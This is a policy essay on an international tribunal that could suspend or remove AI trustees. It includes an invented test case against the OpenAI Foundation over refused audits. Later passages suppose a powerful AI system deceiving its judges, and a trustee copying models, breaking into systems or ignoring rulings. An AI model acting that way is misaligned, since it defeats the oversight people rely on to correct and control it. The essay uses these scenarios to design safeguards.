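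Since 1997, Britain has used special advocates to deal with secret evidence in some cases about deporting people on security grounds. These security-cleared lawyers see the evidence and challenge it for the person facing deportation, who cannot see it. They usually cannot discuss it with that person afterwards, which limits what they can do. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that people detained on security grounds must still be told enough about the accusations to answer them.

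In a case against an AI trustee, the judges and a special advocate would examine the secret documents, and the claimant would receive a summary. If the trustee refused to show them the documents, the judges could assume that the documents supported the claimant. An honest trustee could then protect a toxin recipe without losing its position, because it would have to reveal the recipe only to a few cleared people.

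**Interim suspension.** Three judges could suspend the trustee's powers while the case continued if they found strong evidence of a breach and a risk of irreversible harm. The Latvian case showed that a suspension can amount to a removal, so the judges would need evidence from the start, and the suspension would lapse after 120 days. The tribunal could extend it only if the trustee had delayed the case.

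**Deadlines.** ICANN's bylaws set a six-month target for its arbitrators to decide a case, but a dispute over the ".web" domain lasted from November 2018 to May 2021. An AI tribunal would need to enforce its deadlines. If a panel missed one, the case would pass to five other judges who had followed the written arguments.

The tribunal would need a successor ready to replace a removed trustee, so the trust would always have a reserve board, named in advance and approved by the tribunal each year. Its members would own no shares in the company. In test case A, replacing the foundation's directors would change who appointed the company's board without moving any computers. This would make the handover easier, but the new directors would still have to check that nobody had taken a copy of the weights.

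**Enforcement.** The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But the United States applies it only to commercial disputes, and a court might not regard the removal of a charity's directors as commercial. The AI treaty should therefore require each member to pass a law that makes its courts enforce the tribunal's orders. Texas was able to ignore the ICJ in *Medellín* because the United States had no such law.

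Congress has accepted something similar before. Since 1989, panels of American and Canadian experts have been able to review certain import duties in place of American courts, and American agencies must follow their decisions. But those cases concern the prices of goods such as timber, and Congress would find it much harder to give foreigners a say over the country's leading AI company.

### Test case A from complaint to order

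In this invented example, the OpenAI Foundation has accepted this tribunal, the United States has joined the treaty, and Congress has passed the necessary law. The trust requires an audit of the company's computers every six months. The foundation turns the inspectors away in September 2029 and again on 1 March 2030. The dates follow from the model's deadlines.

| Date in 2030 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | The guardian files a complaint and asks for an interim suspension. |
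| 8 March | The foundation answers that the computers also run secret military work. |
| 11 March | A judge lets the case proceed and orders the foundation to admit inspectors with security clearance within 48 hours. |
| 13 March | The foundation turns the cleared inspectors away. |
| 14 March | Three judges suspend the directors. An administrator takes over their power to choose the company's board and to halt the release of models. |
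| 18 March | The tribunal draws five judges by lot. |
| 15 April | The hearing begins in public. The judges and a special advocate discuss the military work in private. |
| 29 April | The judges find that secrecy did not justify turning away cleared inspectors. They remove the directors who voted to do so. |
| 6 May | The removed directors appeal. |
| 3 June | Five other judges dismiss the appeal. |
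| 4 June | The special member carries out the removal and appoints replacements from the reserve board. |
| 17 June | Delaware's Court of Chancery confirms that the new directors lawfully hold office. |
| 24 June | The new directors take over from the administrator and let the inspectors in. |

The case takes sixteen weeks. That is fast, but the seabed judges took only six weeks to issue their first order, and the facts here are simple. A claim that the directors had enriched themselves would involve years of accounts and might take longer.

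The foundation could have kept its directors by admitting the cleared inspectors on 13 March. The tribunal would then probably have ordered regular audits and closed the case. Most of the evidence for removal comes from the directors' response to the first order, so the judges don't have to decide whether OpenAI's models are dangerous.

The suspension on 14 March depends on the company's staff taking instructions from an administrator they had never met. The confirmation on 17 June depends on Delaware's judges, who would decide only whether the tribunal had the power to order the removal and whether the special member had followed the certificate of incorporation, without repeating the trial. They regularly decide such questions. The Court of Chancery would also keep its own power to remove a disloyal director, so a claimant who could not use the tribunal would be no worse off.

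The US government could still invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did in the Jeppesen case, so Congress would have to state in the enforcing law that a private session with cleared judges was sufficient protection.

### Why states and companies might refuse

The United States and China, the governments whose consent matters most, also have the most to lose, because they would be giving foreign judges power over a technology that might decide which of them was stronger. Neither currently accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, and both would probably want a veto like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

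The best way to get governments to consent to a tribunal is to ask early, before anyone knows which company or country will hold the most powerful AI. A government that expects to lead has little reason to accept a tribunal, but one that might fall behind would want protection from whoever wins. Finke assumes American models are only about seven months ahead of China's, a lead that either side could imagine disappearing. Finke also thinks governments will give up more sovereignty if they fear a technology enough, as they did when they accepted nuclear inspectors.

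Governments can also require a company to consent to a tribunal in exchange for something it needs. Before the US government ended its contractual supervision of some of ICANN's work in 2016, ICANN strengthened its arbitration system and gave outsiders power over its board. Delaware and California had similar leverage over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but the commitments they obtained did not include an outside tribunal. Officials would need another such opportunity, and making demands of OpenAI will become harder as it grows richer and governments come to depend on it.

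### When members starve or punish a tribunal

A government that has consented to a tribunal's jurisdiction can still make the tribunal useless. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven seats and needed three judges for each appeal. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge remained. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to keep the ruling from taking legal force by filing an appeal that nobody can hear.

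In 2020 the European Union, China and other members repaired part of the damage by agreeing to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Arbitrators ruled on China's anti-suit injunctions under that agreement in 2025. But the United States, which caused the problem, has not joined the agreement and is not bound by it.

An AI tribunal could prevent this kind of blockade. The judges would stay in office until their successors arrived, and the appointing committee could fill a vacancy without any government's vote. The founders could also fund the tribunal with an endowment, so that no member could close it by withholding its annual contribution.

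Sanctions on individual judges are harder to prevent. In 2025 the United States sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for crimes such as genocide. The sanctions, imposed mainly over the court's investigations of Israeli leaders and American personnel, froze any assets the officials had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, said he had lost his accounts with American companies and most of his access to banking.

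The United States never joined the ICC, so it had not promised to refrain from interfering with the court's judges. An AI treaty could require such a promise, and other members could forbid their banks to obey sanctions against the tribunal and guarantee the judges' salaries and pensions. None of this would fully protect a judge who wanted to visit the United States or use an American credit card. But the ICC continued to hear cases after the sanctions, so intimidation does not always stop a court. A tribunal that might have to rule against an AI company should also avoid using that company's software in its offices.

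### If the trustee tries to leave

Most treaties let a member withdraw. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Finke recommends only four months, because builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time and members might need to respond quickly to a rival outside the treaty. The sixteen-week case against OpenAI would end just inside Finke's notice period. If a case outlasted the notice period, the home state could escape the judgment by giving notice on the day the guardian filed.

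The treaty could close this gap by keeping a member bound until any case filed before its departure has ended. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Finke also discusses, offers a precedent. A state at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over.

A court's power over a country can also outlast that country's membership. The Philippines left the ICC in 2019, but in 2025 it arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague over killings allegedly committed while it was still a member. By then, a political rival of Duterte was president. A government that still supported its AI trustee would be much less cooperative.

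A company's consent should therefore not depend on its government's. If the United States left the treaty, the OpenAI Foundation's certificate of incorporation would still provide for the special member, and a Delaware court could still recognise the removal. The certificate would also have to stop the foundation from moving to another state or transferring its shares in the company to escape the rule. Congress could override this arrangement with a new law, but it would have to act openly and in time to affect the case.

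A government that runs its own AI project, as in test case B, would be harder to hold to its consent, because that consent would rest on a treaty it could withdraw from and a statute it could repeal.

### Judges who fall under the trustee's influence

A trustee worth trillions of dollars could offer jobs to a judge's relatives, fund research that supports its position or threaten to reveal the judge's private messages. Drawing judges by lot makes this harder, because the trustee would not know in advance whom to influence. Single terms and the ban on later employment remove some of the rewards it could offer. The trustee might still try to influence all fifteen judges, or the committee that appoints them. The judges should therefore publish their finances, and a separate body should have the power to dismiss a corrupt one.

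A powerful AI system could also mislead its judges without corrupting them, which worries Bajgar and Horenovsky. They would give the judges AI tools of their own and let later judges revise a ruling when better tools exposed a deception. An AI system that expected more capable examiners later would have less to gain from lying now.

A later panel could correct a wrong decision to keep a trustee more easily than a wrong decision to remove one. If a bad trustee had kept its position by deceiving the first judges, the later panel could remove it. But if the first judges had removed a good trustee, another board might have been running the technology for years, and changing back could cause more disruption than the mistake. In that case, compensation and a public correction would often be the better remedy. The tools should also come from developers who compete with the trustee, though a competitor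 could have its own reasons to favour removal.

### A ruling that comes too late

Even sixteen weeks may be too long, because a trustee could copy its models, release one or use them to break into other systems within hours of learning about a complaint. Scher and colleagues therefore set their deadlines in hours and days. They hope governments will wait for a ruling before attacking a data centre, but accept that no agreement can stop a country from acting in what it sees as its own defence.

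Interim suspension is a partial answer. The guardian could request it without warning the trustee, and a duty judge could grant it the same day. It would last up to a week, until three judges had heard both sides. The Seabed Authority's Council already has a similar emergency power. A false alarm could interrupt medical or emergency services, so the order should stop new releases and large training runs but leave ordinary services running.

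A suspension works only if somebody obeys it, and a trustee that no longer needed other people's money, electricity, staff or chips could ignore the tribunal. Better procedure would not change that. The founders can reduce the danger by requiring an audit before each increase in the trustee's power. For example, the company could not begin a larger training run until the inspectors had reported on the last one. If the trustee refused an audit, the matter would then reach the judges while the trustee still depended on other people.
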